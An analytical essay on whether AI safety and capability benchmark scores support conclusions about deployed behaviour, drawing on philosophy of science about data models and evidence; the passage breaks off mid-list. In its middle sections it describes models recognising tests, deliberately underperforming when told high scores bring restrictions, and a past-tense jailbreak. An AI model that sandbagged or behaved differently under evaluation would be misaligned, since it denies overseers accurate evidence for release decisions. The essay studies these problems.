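# Capability evaluations as evidence about deployed AI behaviour

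## The question and the terms it needs

In AI research, an evaluation is a procedure that runs an AI model on set tasks or situations and scores what it does. A capability evaluation is meant to measure what the model can do, such as prove theorems or help someone write malware. Developers publish the scores when they release a new model, and companies and governments rely partly on them to decide what to release, permit or buy. But these readers mostly want to know how the system will behave later, in a different setting, when people are using it. Whether a score can support a conclusion about that is partly a technical question. It is also an old question in the philosophy of science, about how records from one setting become evidence for a claim about another.

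In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its new AI model on 1,000 prompts that it should refuse, such as requests for a poison recipe or a script for defrauding pensioners. A grading program marks each reply pass or fail, and all 1,000 pass. A pharmacy chain looking for a customer chatbot sees the perfect score in the sales material and concludes that the AI model will be safe on its helpline.

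The buyer has treated four different things as one. The first is the recorded outputs, which are 1,000 pieces of text. The second is the score, 100%, which the grading program computed from those texts using a rule that somebody chose. The third is a property that the buyer infers from the score, roughly that this AI model can recognise harmful requests and tends to refuse them. The fourth is the deployed behaviour, which is what the released system, with its safeguards, tools and users, does in use.

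Each step from a test score to a claim about deployed behaviour can fail even if the others hold. The grader might pass a reply that opens with a refusal but then supplies the recipe. The grading might be faultless, but the prompts so well known that the AI model was trained on them, in which case the score reflects memory more than any general tendency. Even if the tendency is real and stable, the chatbot might wrongly tell a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, because none of the 1,000 prompts covered drug interactions.

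Real benchmarks come close to this case. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the industry association MLCommons that sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to bad medical advice. A group of specially trained language models judges the replies, people check a small percentage of those judgements, and the chatbot receives one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so the method leaves out hazards that emerge over a long conversation. Ghosh and colleagues say that readers should take the results strictly as measurements for particular hazards and use cases, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety. But they also list informed decisions about "deployment readiness" among the uses of the grades. Evaluators therefore partly encourage the pharmacy chain's hasty inference.

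### What evaluators run, and on what

A benchmark is a standardised evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare AI models. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) divides any such test into a task, a dataset and a metric. In its example, a researcher who wants to know whether an AI model can do maths picks a task (multiplying three-digit integers), writes a dataset of 1,000 problems, and computes a metric such as the share of right answers. The researcher can assess the model's ability to do maths only through its performance on the task.

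Researchers and buyers want different things from a benchmark. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, take an existing definition of a benchmark as something a research community adopts to compare methods, and revise it so that the users are people making decisions. Across 26 popular benchmarks, they identified 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead a decision-maker. All 26 carried significant risk on at least one of five dimensions, such as correctness or coverage. Their method is deliberately pessimistic, assuming that each failure will happen unless the benchmark's public documentation shows a countermeasure. The severity figures are expert guesses, and when five reviewers scored the same benchmark separately, their agreement was only moderate. The study is a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but it does not measure how often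 buyers have drawn false conclusions.

The harness is the software around an AI model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, budgets and retries. An AI model that gets one attempt at a problem and no calculator may look much weaker than the same model with ten attempts and a calculator. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out an AI model's best performance, for instance by trying different instructions or letting it reason for longer. OECS notes that choices about how to obtain outputs can lead to drastically different conclusions about ability, and that these choices may serve different purposes, since one evaluator wants to see a model at its best and another wants to find where it fails.

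A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks certain replies or training that teaches the AI model to refuse. Some safeguards are part of the AI model and others are part of the product around it. If the developer ran the 1,000 prompts with a filter switched on and the pharmacy chain connects to a version without it, the score is for a different system from the one the pharmacy chain bought. Developers also sometimes test without a filter that the product has, which may make the product look worse than it is.

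### Capability and propensity

A capability is what an AI model can do when it is directed at a task and conditions favour success. A propensity is what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. The 1,000 refusals in the invented case are mostly evidence about propensity. The AI model declined plain requests for a poison recipe, but it may still be able to provide one to a user who asks differently.

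*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (successfully showing it). According to OECS, an AI model can pass a test through a shortcut without having the ability being tested, or fail because of an incidental demand of the task despite having the ability. A low score on a test for dangerous knowledge may therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the evaluators elicited it badly, or that the model declined to use it.

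Capability alone also gives a poor forecast of what a system will achieve. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers the example of an AI system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills would suggest. The paper goes on to propose a mathematics for propensities, and the contrast with the usual mathematics for capabilities is instructive. The usual approach comes from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that estimates ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. In its simplest form, with $\theta$ for ability and $b$ for the difficulty of a task,

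$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

In a capability test, the chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches certainty as ability increases. With a propensity, both too much and too little can cause failure. An AI agent that manages someone's savings, for example, may fail by being too reckless or too timid. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which supplies test items for the new approach, therefore gives each item a lower and an upper bound instead of a single difficulty. Whether an AI model's position on a scale such as risk aversion is good or bad then depends on the task. The paper's procedure also shifts an AI model along a scale from −3 to +3 by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives it. If instructions can move a propensity that easily, the value measured in a test harness may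 differ from the value in a product that has its own instructions.

The deployment environment also matters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, argue that AI systems could escape human control only if they had the capability and the propensity to do so and were deployed in an environment that allowed it. The environment covers what people use a system for and its technical and institutional setting, including what it can access and what it is permitted to do. The same three factors apply to less extreme harms. For example, a chatbot that invents a drug dosage does more damage on a pharmacy helpline than in a game.

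### Measuring a thing and having evidence about it

Counting the dangerous replies in the helpline's logs after launch measures deployed behaviour for the period the logs cover. Running the 1,000 test prompts measures how the AI model replied to those prompts on that day. When the pharmacy chain is deciding whether to buy, the helpline does not yet exist, so the chain can only have evidence about the helpline's behaviour and cannot measure it.

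Evidence comes in degrees, and the likelihood ratio is a standard way of expressing them. It is how much more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{hypothesis})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{rival})}$$

If a blood test comes back positive for 90% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of the disease. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. If one person in a hundred has the disease, a positive result raises the probability that a patient has it from 1% to about 15%, which is a large change, but the patient is still probably healthy.

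For the pharmacy chain, the hypothesis is that the system will be safe on the helpline, and the rival is that it will not. A safe system would be expected to get a perfect score, so the top of the fraction is high. The bottom is the probability that an unsafe system would also have passed all 1,000 prompts, and the sales material contains no figure for it. If the prompts are so easy that nearly every chatbot on the market passes them, the ratio is close to 1 and the perfect score gives the chain almost no evidence that the system will be safe.

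### Three answers

There are three broad positions on what a score tells anyone about deployed behaviour.

- A score measures deployed behaviour. The pharmacy chain is relying on this view without having said so. It requires that customers' requests are, in effect, random draws from the same pool as the test prompts, and that nothing else about the system changes. Even then the arithmetic is sobering. At 95% confidence, 1,000 passes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, because $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. Over a million such requests, that allows for some 3,000 failures.
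- A score is indirect evidence, and how much it is worth depends on further assumptions. Some of these are that the grader marked correctly, that the prompts resemble what customers will ask, that the product contains the same AI model behind the same safeguards, and that refusals in single exchanges carry over to long conversations. On this view, finding out more about any of the assumptions changes what the score is worth, even though the score itself stays the same.
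- A score is no evidence at all where an AI model can behave differently under test. The worry is evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. An AI model that spots the test and behaves well for its duration would pass whether or not it is safe, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1. There is a gap in this argument between "can behave differently" and "would do so reliably enough to pass every time", and the case for the position depends on closing it.

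### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) contains the best-known official statement on this question. It uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on tests before deployment "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Over 100 experts helped produce the report, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

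Utility and risk should be considered separately here because errors about each have different consequences. Bengio and colleagues think tests tend to overstate how useful AI systems are, since the systems often do impressively in controlled settings and worse outside them. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to spend considerable effort fixing its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. They attribute the gap to tests that are out of date or too narrow, and to data contamination, where developers have trained a model on the same questions that evaluators later ask. For risk, the danger is that an evaluation finds no problem and the system later causes harm.

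A clean evaluation result might mislead for several reasons. Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to assess. For example, an AI model can use a shortcut to reach the right answer on a multiple-choice test. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system might fail. Researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that 1,000 present-tense prompts would never have revealed. Red-teaming, in which people hunt for failures and adapt as they go, is more flexible, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low.

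Bengio and colleagues' most striking example is a set of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. For a buyer worried about such errors, those scores had a likelihood ratio near 1. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. A narrower reading is that the benchmarks did not test for these errors and that a better test might have caught them. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which AI models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The study shows that a strong score is not a guarantee, but without a failure rate for models with weaker scores,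 it cannot show that the scores were uninformative.

Bengio and colleagues still count evaluations among the main tools for managing risk, and their position is closest to the view that scores are indirect evidence. But they also report developments that lend support to the bleaker view. AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release. However, these findings also come from experiments, and Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour in experimental settings may not carry over to deployment. The evaluation gap therefore applies to the evidence for deception under test as well as to the pharmacy chain's perfect score.

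## How raw data become a result that can test a claim

Before scientists can test a claim, they have to turn their raw data into the kind of result the claim predicts. To get a melting point from thermometer readings, for example, they have to discard some readings, correct others and average what remains. A mistake at this stage can lead them to reject a true theory or keep a false one.

Suppes (1962) argued in *Models of Data* that scientists compare a theory with a data model, a simplified and statistically checked version of their raw records, rather than with the records themselves. Several further layers lie between the theory and the laboratory. Most later philosophers writing on this subject start from his account.

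### Suppes's hierarchy

Suppes's example is a learning experiment. A person sits at a panel with two keys, 20 cm apart. When a signal light comes on, the person presses one of the keys, and then a light comes on above one of them. This happens 600 times. The experimenter fixes the odds in advance, for instance a 60% chance that the left light follows a left press.

According to the theory under test, each light draws the person slightly towards the key below it. Let $p_n$ be the probability of pressing left on trial $n$, and let $\theta$ be a learning rate between 0 and 1. Then

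$$p_{n+1} = \begin{cases} (1-\theta)\,p_n + \theta & \text{after a left light} \\ (1-\theta)\,p_n & \text{after a right light} \end{cases}$$

If $\theta$ is 0.1, someone who was equally likely to press either key will press left with probability 55% after a left light and 45% after a right light.

Nobody can check this against the notebook line by line. The notebook lists which key the person pressed and which light came on. It has no column for $p_n$ or $\theta$, and the theory concerns infinite runs of trials, which no experiment can supply. Suppes therefore arranged the problem in levels, from the most abstract down to the room itself:

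- The learning theory, where the problems are to estimate $\theta$ and to see how well the theory fits.
- Models of the experiment, which cover every sequence of 600 trials that could occur, together with the planned odds for the lights. Each trial has four possible outcomes, so there are $4^{600}$ sequences.
- Models of the data, which contain the sequences that, say, 40 people actually produced.
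- Experimental design, such as randomising left and right and assigning people to groups.
- "Ceteris paribus" (other things being equal) conditions, such as the absence of loud noises and bad smells.

The 40 sequences count as a data model only if they pass statistical tests of whether the lights behaved as planned. Suppes mentions testing whether each person got roughly the intended odds, whether the odds stayed the same throughout, and whether each light was independent of earlier presses and lights. For example, if someone pressed left 300 times, the left light should have followed about 180 times. A count of 230 would almost certainly mean something was wrong with the apparatus.

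These tests check whether the experimenter ran the experiment properly, and none of them refers to the learning theory. They have to come first, because otherwise a bad fit between the theory and the data might be due to faulty lights. Suppes complained that scientists sometimes take a badly run experiment to refute a theory that it never really tested.

He also thought that experimenters in his own field were careless about this. To produce 60% odds, some of them arranged for the light to follow exactly six of every ten presses. If the lights were random, a block of ten would come out at exactly six only about a quarter of the time, and thirty such blocks in a row would have a probability of about one in $10^{18}$. A person who noticed the pattern could also predict some of the lights, which the theory does not account for.

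A schedule can pass all three tests and still have a pattern. Suppes imagined a sceptic who finds out the longest pattern the tests can detect and builds a schedule with a pattern one step longer. His practical answer was that careful experimenters take their sequence from a published table of random numbers, which other people have already tested in many ways.

The lowest levels of Suppes's hierarchy are harder to deal with. If the room was much brighter on the left, people might press left more often for reasons unrelated to learning. Suppes leaves such facts out of the data model, which he restricts to features of the experiment that have a counterpart in the theory. He concedes that experimenters usually don't report these facts, so a reader who receives only the data model has to trust that no such problem occurred. In *Lessons from the Large Hadron Collider for model-based experimentation*,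 Karaca makes a related objection from particle physics, that Suppes's hierarchy has no concept for modelling how experimenters acquire their data.

### Data and phenomena

Suppes focused mainly on the form data must take before anyone can compare them with a theory. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, argued that data are evidence for phenomena, which are stable and repeatable features of the world, such as lead's melting point of about 327 °C. Scientists detect phenomena using data, which are records such as thermometer readings, photographs and test scores. Theories explain phenomena but usually do not predict or explain data.

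Experimenters estimate the melting point of lead from repeated measurements rather than reading it directly off a thermometer. In a standard method, the experimenter puts powdered lead in a very thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and takes a reading when the tube changes colour. The reading varies slightly each time. Suppose that 25 readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the small disturbances that cause this scatter are independent, similar in size, and as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, and if their effects add together, then the average is a good estimate of the melting point. Its standard error, a measure of how far off the average is likely to be, is $0.5/\sqrt{25} = 0.1$ °C. The experimenter might then report 327.5 ± 0.1 °C, even if none of the 25 readings was 327.5 °C.

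This calculation assumes that nothing pushes all the readings in the same direction. But the sensor is outside the tube, so its temperature always differs a little from that of the lead. If the difference makes every reading 0.3 °C too low, taking 10,000 readings will produce a very precise result that is still 0.3 °C too low.

A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at around 327 °C, but not why the fourth reading was 327.9, because that reading also depended on the purity of the sample, the starting temperature of the thermometer and how quickly the observer noticed the colour change. No single theory covers all of these factors, and their mixture will be slightly different for the next reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes how the heavy footsteps of Bernard Katz's teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside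 were among the things that disturbed Katz's equipment when he recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres. Katz needed to know whether his recordings were reliable despite such disturbances, which didn't require a theory that predicted each number.

Woodward (1989) points out that claims about phenomena are open to subtler errors than claims about data. An observer who misreads a dial has made a mistake about data. Someone who infers a phenomenon may also have missed a confounding factor, made a statistical error or mistaken an effect of the instrument for a real one. In the 1920s, for instance, assistants in Pettersson's laboratory in Vienna watched a screen for faint flashes, which they took as evidence that certain elements gave off charged particles under bombardment. James Chadwick visited from a rival laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal runs with runs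 in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both.

Bogen and Woodward expect a real phenomenon to show up under different procedures. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN found evidence for weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles, in roughly 100 of about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks. Physicists at the American laboratory NAL found such evidence in 8 of some 330 records from electronic detectors. Because two very different kinds of data supported the same conclusion, it was less likely that either result was an artifact of the equipment.

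Scientists usually leave individual data points unexplained, but one exception is an outlier they want to drop. In 1912, while measuring the charge of the electron with drops of oil, Robert Millikan wrote "Publish" next to the data for one drop. When the charge he calculated from it disagreed with his other results, he wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out, and he never published a reason. An outlier may well come from a fault in the apparatus, but an experimenter who drops it without finding the fault is choosing the data to suit the expected answer.

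### Seven ways that theory gets into data

In *Towards a Taxonomy of the Model-Ladenness of Data*, Bokulich argues that scientists produce data using theoretical models (simplified representations of how something works) and computer simulations, as well as statistical operations such as averaging and discarding outliers. She also argues that Suppes and most of his successors never examined how scientists use models and simulations for this purpose. She describes seven ways they do so, with examples from the earth sciences.

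The most common way to turn raw data into a result is conversion, in which an instrument measures one quantity and researchers calculate another from it. A mercury thermometer shows the height of a column, which its scale converts into a temperature. To find the depth of an oil reservoir, geoscientists send a sound wave down and time the echo. If $t$ is the time for the round trip and $v$ is the speed of sound in the ground, the depth is $vt/2$. A two-second echo means a depth of 2 km if sound travels at 2 km per second, and 3 km if it travels at 3 km per second. The speed depends on the rock, so geoscientists must first build a three-dimensional model of the layers, using boreholes and seismic images.

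Correction means removing unwanted influences by calculation. Small variations in gravity can reveal an earthquake fault, but gravity also varies with latitude, altitude and the surrounding hills. Latitude alone can change it by 5,000 milligals (a milligal is about a millionth of the Earth's normal gravity), and the terrain can add tens of milligals in the mountains. Geoscientists can't shield a gravity meter from a mountain's pull, as a laboratory scientist might shield an experiment from an unwanted influence, so they estimate the pull and subtract it.

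Interpolation estimates values that nobody measured. A survey team looking for iron ore may have magnetic readings from only parts of a region and use a statistical model of how the field varies over distance to estimate the rest. Scaling is needed when data were measured at a different scale from the one required. Laboratories measure how easily water passes through small cores of sediment, while a groundwater simulation may need one value for a large block of an aquifer that covers hundreds of square kilometres. Simple averaging is risky because this property can vary by several orders of magnitude within one aquifer.

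Data fusion combines records of different kinds. To build a timeline of the Earth's history, geologists have to reconcile volcanic ash, fossils and chemical traces from distant sites, some of which contradict one another. The geologist Peter Sadler compares well-dated ash layers to nails, because the computer program that fits the records together can't move them. The first and last fossils of a species are like jacks, because the species probably lived both earlier and later than its known fossils, so the program may extend its range. Other records are like clamps, because the program may narrow their range of possible dates.

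In data assimilation, scientists repeatedly combine measurements with the output of a simulation, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose a simulation of a volcano predicts that the ground has risen 10 cm, with a standard error of 2 cm, while instruments show 14 cm, with a standard error of 1 cm. If the two errors are independent, the usual weighting by the inverse square of the standard error gives the measurement four times the weight of the simulation and a combined estimate of 13.2 cm. Volcanologists are developing much more elaborate methods of this kind to forecast eruptions.

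Scientists generate the last category, synthetic data, by simulation rather than measurement, mostly to test the other six techniques. To check a method for correcting gaps in the fossil record, for example, researchers can invent a complete history of species diversity, delete parts of it in known ways, and see whether the method recovers the original. Bokulich treats passing such a test as a minimum requirement. A method that fails is unlikely to work on real fossils, and one that passes may still not work on them because the real record is more complicated.

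Bokulich's main conclusion is that processed data are often more accurate than raw data. The gravity survey is a good example, because its uncorrected readings would be useless for finding a fault. But she warns that careless processing can introduce artefacts, which are features of a dataset that come from the method rather than the world. For example, if geoscientists overlook a patch of rock in which sound travels unusually fast, the echoes from below it will return early, and a flat layer will look like a hill. Bokulich therefore thinks we have to judge case by case whether processing improves data.

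### Accurate enough for what?

No data model is perfectly accurate, so users need another standard for deciding whether to rely on one. In *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) propose asking whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Their simplest example is a rain gauge that shows 35 mm after a windy week, when some of the rain has blown past the opening. The reading is too low, but it is adequate for someone who only wants to know whether more than 10 mm fell.

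Adequacy also depends on what other information the user has. Suppose a meteorologist adds up a year of uncorrected readings and the total is 8% off. The readings were adequate for an estimate to within 10%, but not to within 5%. With good wind records and an equation for how much rain the gauge loses in wind, the meteorologist might get within 5% from the same readings. A colleague who already knew the true rainfall could instead use the readings and the equation to estimate the wind.

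Their larger example is a reconstruction of global temperature over the past 11,300 years, which Shaun Marcott and colleagues built from published records for 73 sites. Marcott's team wanted to know how unusual recent temperatures are, but their method smoothed out short swings, which might have hidden earlier warm spells and made the present look more exceptional than it is. To find out how much was missing, they applied the method to synthetic data with rapid swings. Their standard reconstruction had implied that recent temperatures were warmer than those in about 82% of the period. After they allowed for the missing variation, the figure fell to about 72%. The smoothing would have been much less of a concern for someone studying only the slow trend over thousands of years.

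Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that this standard can be a poor tool when some people generate data and others use them. In the rain gauge example, the weather station's staff don't know whether a future user will need the total to within 10% or 5%, and the user may not know how exposed the gauge was to the wind. The readings may still be adequate or inadequate for the user's purpose, but neither party knows enough to tell which.

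Bokulich and Parker were partly reacting to Bas van Fraassen, who thinks that a scientist who accepts a data model can't also ask whether it matches the world. In a 2008 book, he imagines that he has graphed the growth of Princeton's deer population and that a theory fits the graph. A critic asks whether the theory also fits the deer. Van Fraassen replies that for him this is the same as asking whether it fits the graph, since the graph is "my representation of the deer population growth". The same curve could have shown the growth of someone's savings. On his account, it is relevant to a theory about deer because somebody uses it to represent the deer. That person can't then doubt whether the theory fits the deer without withdrawing the graph.

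Van Fraassen is right that it would be odd to present a graph as the growth of the deer population and then claim to have no idea whether the population grew that way, but this applies only to people who fully endorse the graph. Bokulich and Parker reply that good scientists often use data models they know to be somewhat wrong, as the meteorologist does with the gauge, and attach error bars that they may know are imperfect too. The argument has even less force for a stranger who is handed the graph. If the survey team only counted deer near roads, the stranger can sensibly ask whether the theory fits the graph but not the deer population.

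### Can data leave the laboratory?

Bogen and Woodward describe data as "idiosyncratic to particular experimental contexts", and say that data typically can't occur outside those contexts. Lead melts wherever it gets hot enough, but each reading of its melting point comes from one sample, one thermometer and one observer. This suggests that other scientists can use the claim about the phenomenon, but have little use for data that make sense only where they were produced.

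In 2009 the philosopher Sabina Leonelli challenged the idea that data are "unavoidably embedded in one experimental context". She argued that data can remain useful as evidence in new settings if somebody packages them suitably. In biology, archivists and database curators put a great deal of work into this packaging. Leonelli also holds what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* calls a relational view, on which an object counts as data only when somebody treats it as potential evidence. A tourist's photograph of a plant in a remote region could become data years later, when a botanist wants to know what plants there look like.

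Bogen and Woodward are partly addressing a different question from Leonelli. They mostly describe how data are produced, while Leonelli describes what people can do with the data afterwards. For example, only a bubble chamber can produce a bubble chamber photograph, but a physicist on another continent can still study it. The two sides do disagree about whether later scientists can work with the data themselves or only with the original team's conclusions.

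The history of science supports Leonelli's view on that question. Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test a gas by mixing it with nitric oxide and recording how far water rose in a tube. Priestley thought the water level indicated how much phlogiston the gas contained. Phlogiston was a substance that burning things supposedly released. Lavoisier eventually rejected phlogiston and took the water level as a measure of oxygen, but he went on reporting the same levels as Priestley. Priestley's conclusions about phlogiston alone would have been much less useful to him.

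Bokulich and Parker agree with Leonelli that the same data can be evidence for different things, but they add that the causes that produced the data limit what those things can be. Rain gauge readings, for example, can be evidence about rain or wind, but not about the mass of a distant asteroid.

A later user therefore needs to know something about those causes. When Marcott's team reused the 73 temperature records, it recalibrated some with newer methods for converting radiocarbon dates into calendar dates. That would have been much harder if the earlier researchers had kept only the calendar dates. The peculiarities that Bogen and Woodward describe are a reason to share data together with their history, a combination that the philosopher Nora Mills Boyd calls enriched evidence.

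## Why evidence includes the record of how it was made

*Evidence Enriched* (Boyd, 2018) argues that information about how scientists collected and processed their data is part of the evidence, not just a useful addition to it, and that a result can't test a theory without it. The paper is about natural science and does not discuss AI.

### Boyd's argument

Boyd starts from a problem raised by the physicist Pierre Duhem. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments, the sample and much else. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further, holding that experience only ever tests science as a whole. Both relied on practical judgement to decide what to give up. For Duhem this was the physicist's "good sense", and for Quine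 it was a preference for simple theories and small changes. Boyd objects that this leaves unclear how the world constrains what scientists believe. She accepts that results depend on theory, but tries to show that they can still constrain theories.

Her argument has five steps:

1. A theory of nature has to be consistent with the available evidence. Scientists may keep working on a theory that conflicts with some of it, but eventually they have to resolve the conflict.
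2. Scientific results often contradict one another.
3. No theory can be consistent with statements that contradict one another, so the evidence can't simply be the results.
4. The contradictions disappear when scientists attach to each result the assumptions behind it. "The rate is 500" contradicts "the rate is 68", but "if these assumptions hold, the rate is 500" does not contradict "if those other assumptions hold, the rate is 68".
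5. The evidence therefore consists of results together with a record of how scientists produced them.

The two rates come from Boyd's example, the Hubble parameter, which is the rate at which the universe is expanding today. Edwin Hubble's 1929 value was roughly 500 km/s per megaparsec, meaning that a galaxy recedes that much faster for every additional megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years) of distance. In 2016 the Planck satellite team published a value of 67.8 ± 0.9.

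Boyd does not go into the assumptions behind the two numbers, but they are easy to illustrate. Hubble compared the speeds of galaxies with their distances, and his distances depended on Cepheids, stars that brighten and dim in a regular cycle. The length of the cycle indicates a Cepheid's true luminosity $L$. Comparing this with the amount of light $F$ that arrives at the Earth gives the distance:

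$$d = \sqrt{\frac{L}{4\pi F}}$$

In 1952 the astronomer Walter Baade reported that there are two kinds of Cepheid, and that astronomers had in effect been using the luminosities of the fainter kind for the brighter one. The brighter stars were about four times as luminous as Hubble had assumed, so the galaxies were about twice as far away. That correction alone would have cut Hubble's figure of 500 to about 250, and later corrections reduced it further. The Planck figure doesn't depend on Cepheids. The Planck team measured faint radiation left over from the early universe and used a standard cosmological model to calculate the expansion rate.

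In *Boyd's “Evidence Enriched”*, a handout for a graduate seminar, Bakshi (2022) objects that Boyd is attacking a straw man, since nobody believes that evidence is just whatever numbers scientists report. Some philosophers, for example, hold that evidence is knowledge, and nobody can know two things that contradict each other. This is a fair complaint about how Boyd argues, but it weakens her conclusion less. Someone who thinks evidence is knowledge still has to decide whether Hubble's 500 belongs to it, and can't do so responsibly without finding out how he got it. An astronomer who wants to discard the old figure also has to find this out. Its disagreement with newer figures isn't reason enough to discard it, because the newer ones might be wrong.

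### Results, lines of evidence and metadata

Boyd uses "empirical result" to cover the original records and every processed version of them. With a digital telescope, for instance, astronomers correct the raw exposures for faulty pixels, align them to common coordinates, and add them together to get a final image. The raw exposures and the output of each step are all empirical results. A line of evidence is the whole sequence, from the first records to a result that can constrain a theory, such as the value of a parameter. Suppes's data models would be results partway along such a line.

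Metadata are information about these results. Provenance metadata describe how the data were collected. For a piece of volcanic rock, they include the field campaign, the person who picked it up, the coordinates, the date and time, the weather, the condition of the specimen, and notes on anything unusual. Workflow metadata describe how the data were processed. If a laboratory dates the rock by the potassium-argon method, they include the instrument, the correction for argon from the air, the decay rates, the formula for the age, and the assumption that no other stray argon got into the rock.

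The formula shows how much can depend on one such entry. Potassium-40 decays slowly, and about a tenth of the decays produce argon-40, which escapes from molten rock but stays trapped in solid rock. Let $A$ be the number of argon atoms that decay has produced since the rock solidified, and $K$ the number of potassium-40 atoms that remain. The age is then

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda_A}\cdot\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

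where $\lambda$ is the overall decay rate ($5.54 \times 10^{-10}$ per year) and $\lambda_A$ is the rate of the decays that produce argon ($0.58 \times 10^{-10}$ per year). With one argon atom for every 1,000 potassium atoms, the rock is about 17 million years old. But if a quarter of that argon came from the air and the laboratory didn't subtract it, the true age is only about 13 million years. A geologist who has only the figure of 17 million years can't tell whether the laboratory made the correction.

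Boyd calls a line of evidence together with its metadata an enriched line of evidence. The total evidence that theories have to be consistent with is made up of many of these. She points out that a number such as 125 GeV or 13.8 billion years means nothing without some such background. (The first is the mass of the Higgs boson and the second is the age of the universe.)

### When a result fits the theory under test

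Even a fully documented result may be no use for testing a particular theory. Boyd calls a result "well-adapted" to a theory if every assumption built into it is either compatible with the theory or such that replacing it with a compatible one would not change whether the result and the theory agree. A compatible assumption doesn't contradict the theory and uses concepts that the theory also contains. Agreement also depends on the field's standards, such as its threshold for statistical significance.

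Boyd rejects the simpler requirement that every assumption be compatible with the theory. The reason is a case Ronald Laymon described, the Michelson-Morley experiment. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. They sent light along two arms at right angles and watched for a shift in the interference pattern as they rotated the apparatus. Michelson calculated the expected shift using a simplified theory of light rays that was formally inconsistent with the aether theory under test.

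The inconsistency didn't matter, because of the sizes involved. The experiment was sensitive to effects proportional to the square of $v/c$, the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light. With consistent assumptions, Michelson would have had to add a correction proportional to the fourth power. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 km/s and light travels at about 300,000 km/s, so

$$\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^2 = 10^{-8}, \qquad \left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^4 = 10^{-16}$$

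The correction would have been about a hundred million times smaller than the effect they were looking for, and the apparatus could not have detected it.

A result can be well-adapted and still be badly wrong, because Boyd's definition doesn't require the assumptions to be true. *Counting the Deer in Princeton* (2018), a hostile review on a philosophy blog, gives the example of a scientist who estimates the number of deer in a town by counting hoof marks and dividing by four. A deer leaves many more than four hoof marks, so the estimate is far too high. But it is well-adapted by Boyd's definition, because a theory of how deer populations grow doesn't cover hoof marks and is therefore compatible with the assumption that each deer leaves exactly four.

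The blog post's main complaint is closely related, though it doesn't make this point about the definition. Its author thinks that metadata serves chiefly to assure readers that a measurement faithfully reflects the quantity it is meant to measure, and that Boyd ignores this. In one of the post's examples, physicists launched a satellite with an uncalibrated instrument for measuring ions. Its readings disagreed wildly with earlier ones, and the physicists published a method for calibrating the instrument in flight rather than a new estimate of the number of ions.

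Boyd touches on accuracy when she mentions that researchers who begin to doubt an instrument's calibration may have to go back and check it. But accuracy plays no part in her definitions, and this may be deliberate. In her doctoral dissertation, *Scientific Progress at the Boundaries of Experience* (2018), she describes her account as "strictly anti-realist", which roughly means that it doesn't treat scientific success as finding the truth about what lies behind the evidence. Anyone who plans to act on a result also needs the assumptions to be accurate enough for their purpose, which is the standard Bokulich and Parker apply to data models. Boyd's proposal would still work with this requirement added.

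### Rewinding a result

When a result is not well-adapted to a theory, scientists can sometimes use the metadata to find the step that introduced the unsuitable assumption, go back to the record from before that step, and process it again with assumptions that suit the theory.

Boyd's main example is a set of old Chinese astronomical records. The observers sorted new objects in the sky into categories that don't match modern ones:

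- *Hui-hsing*, or "broom stars", had a definite tail, and astronomers now class them as comets.
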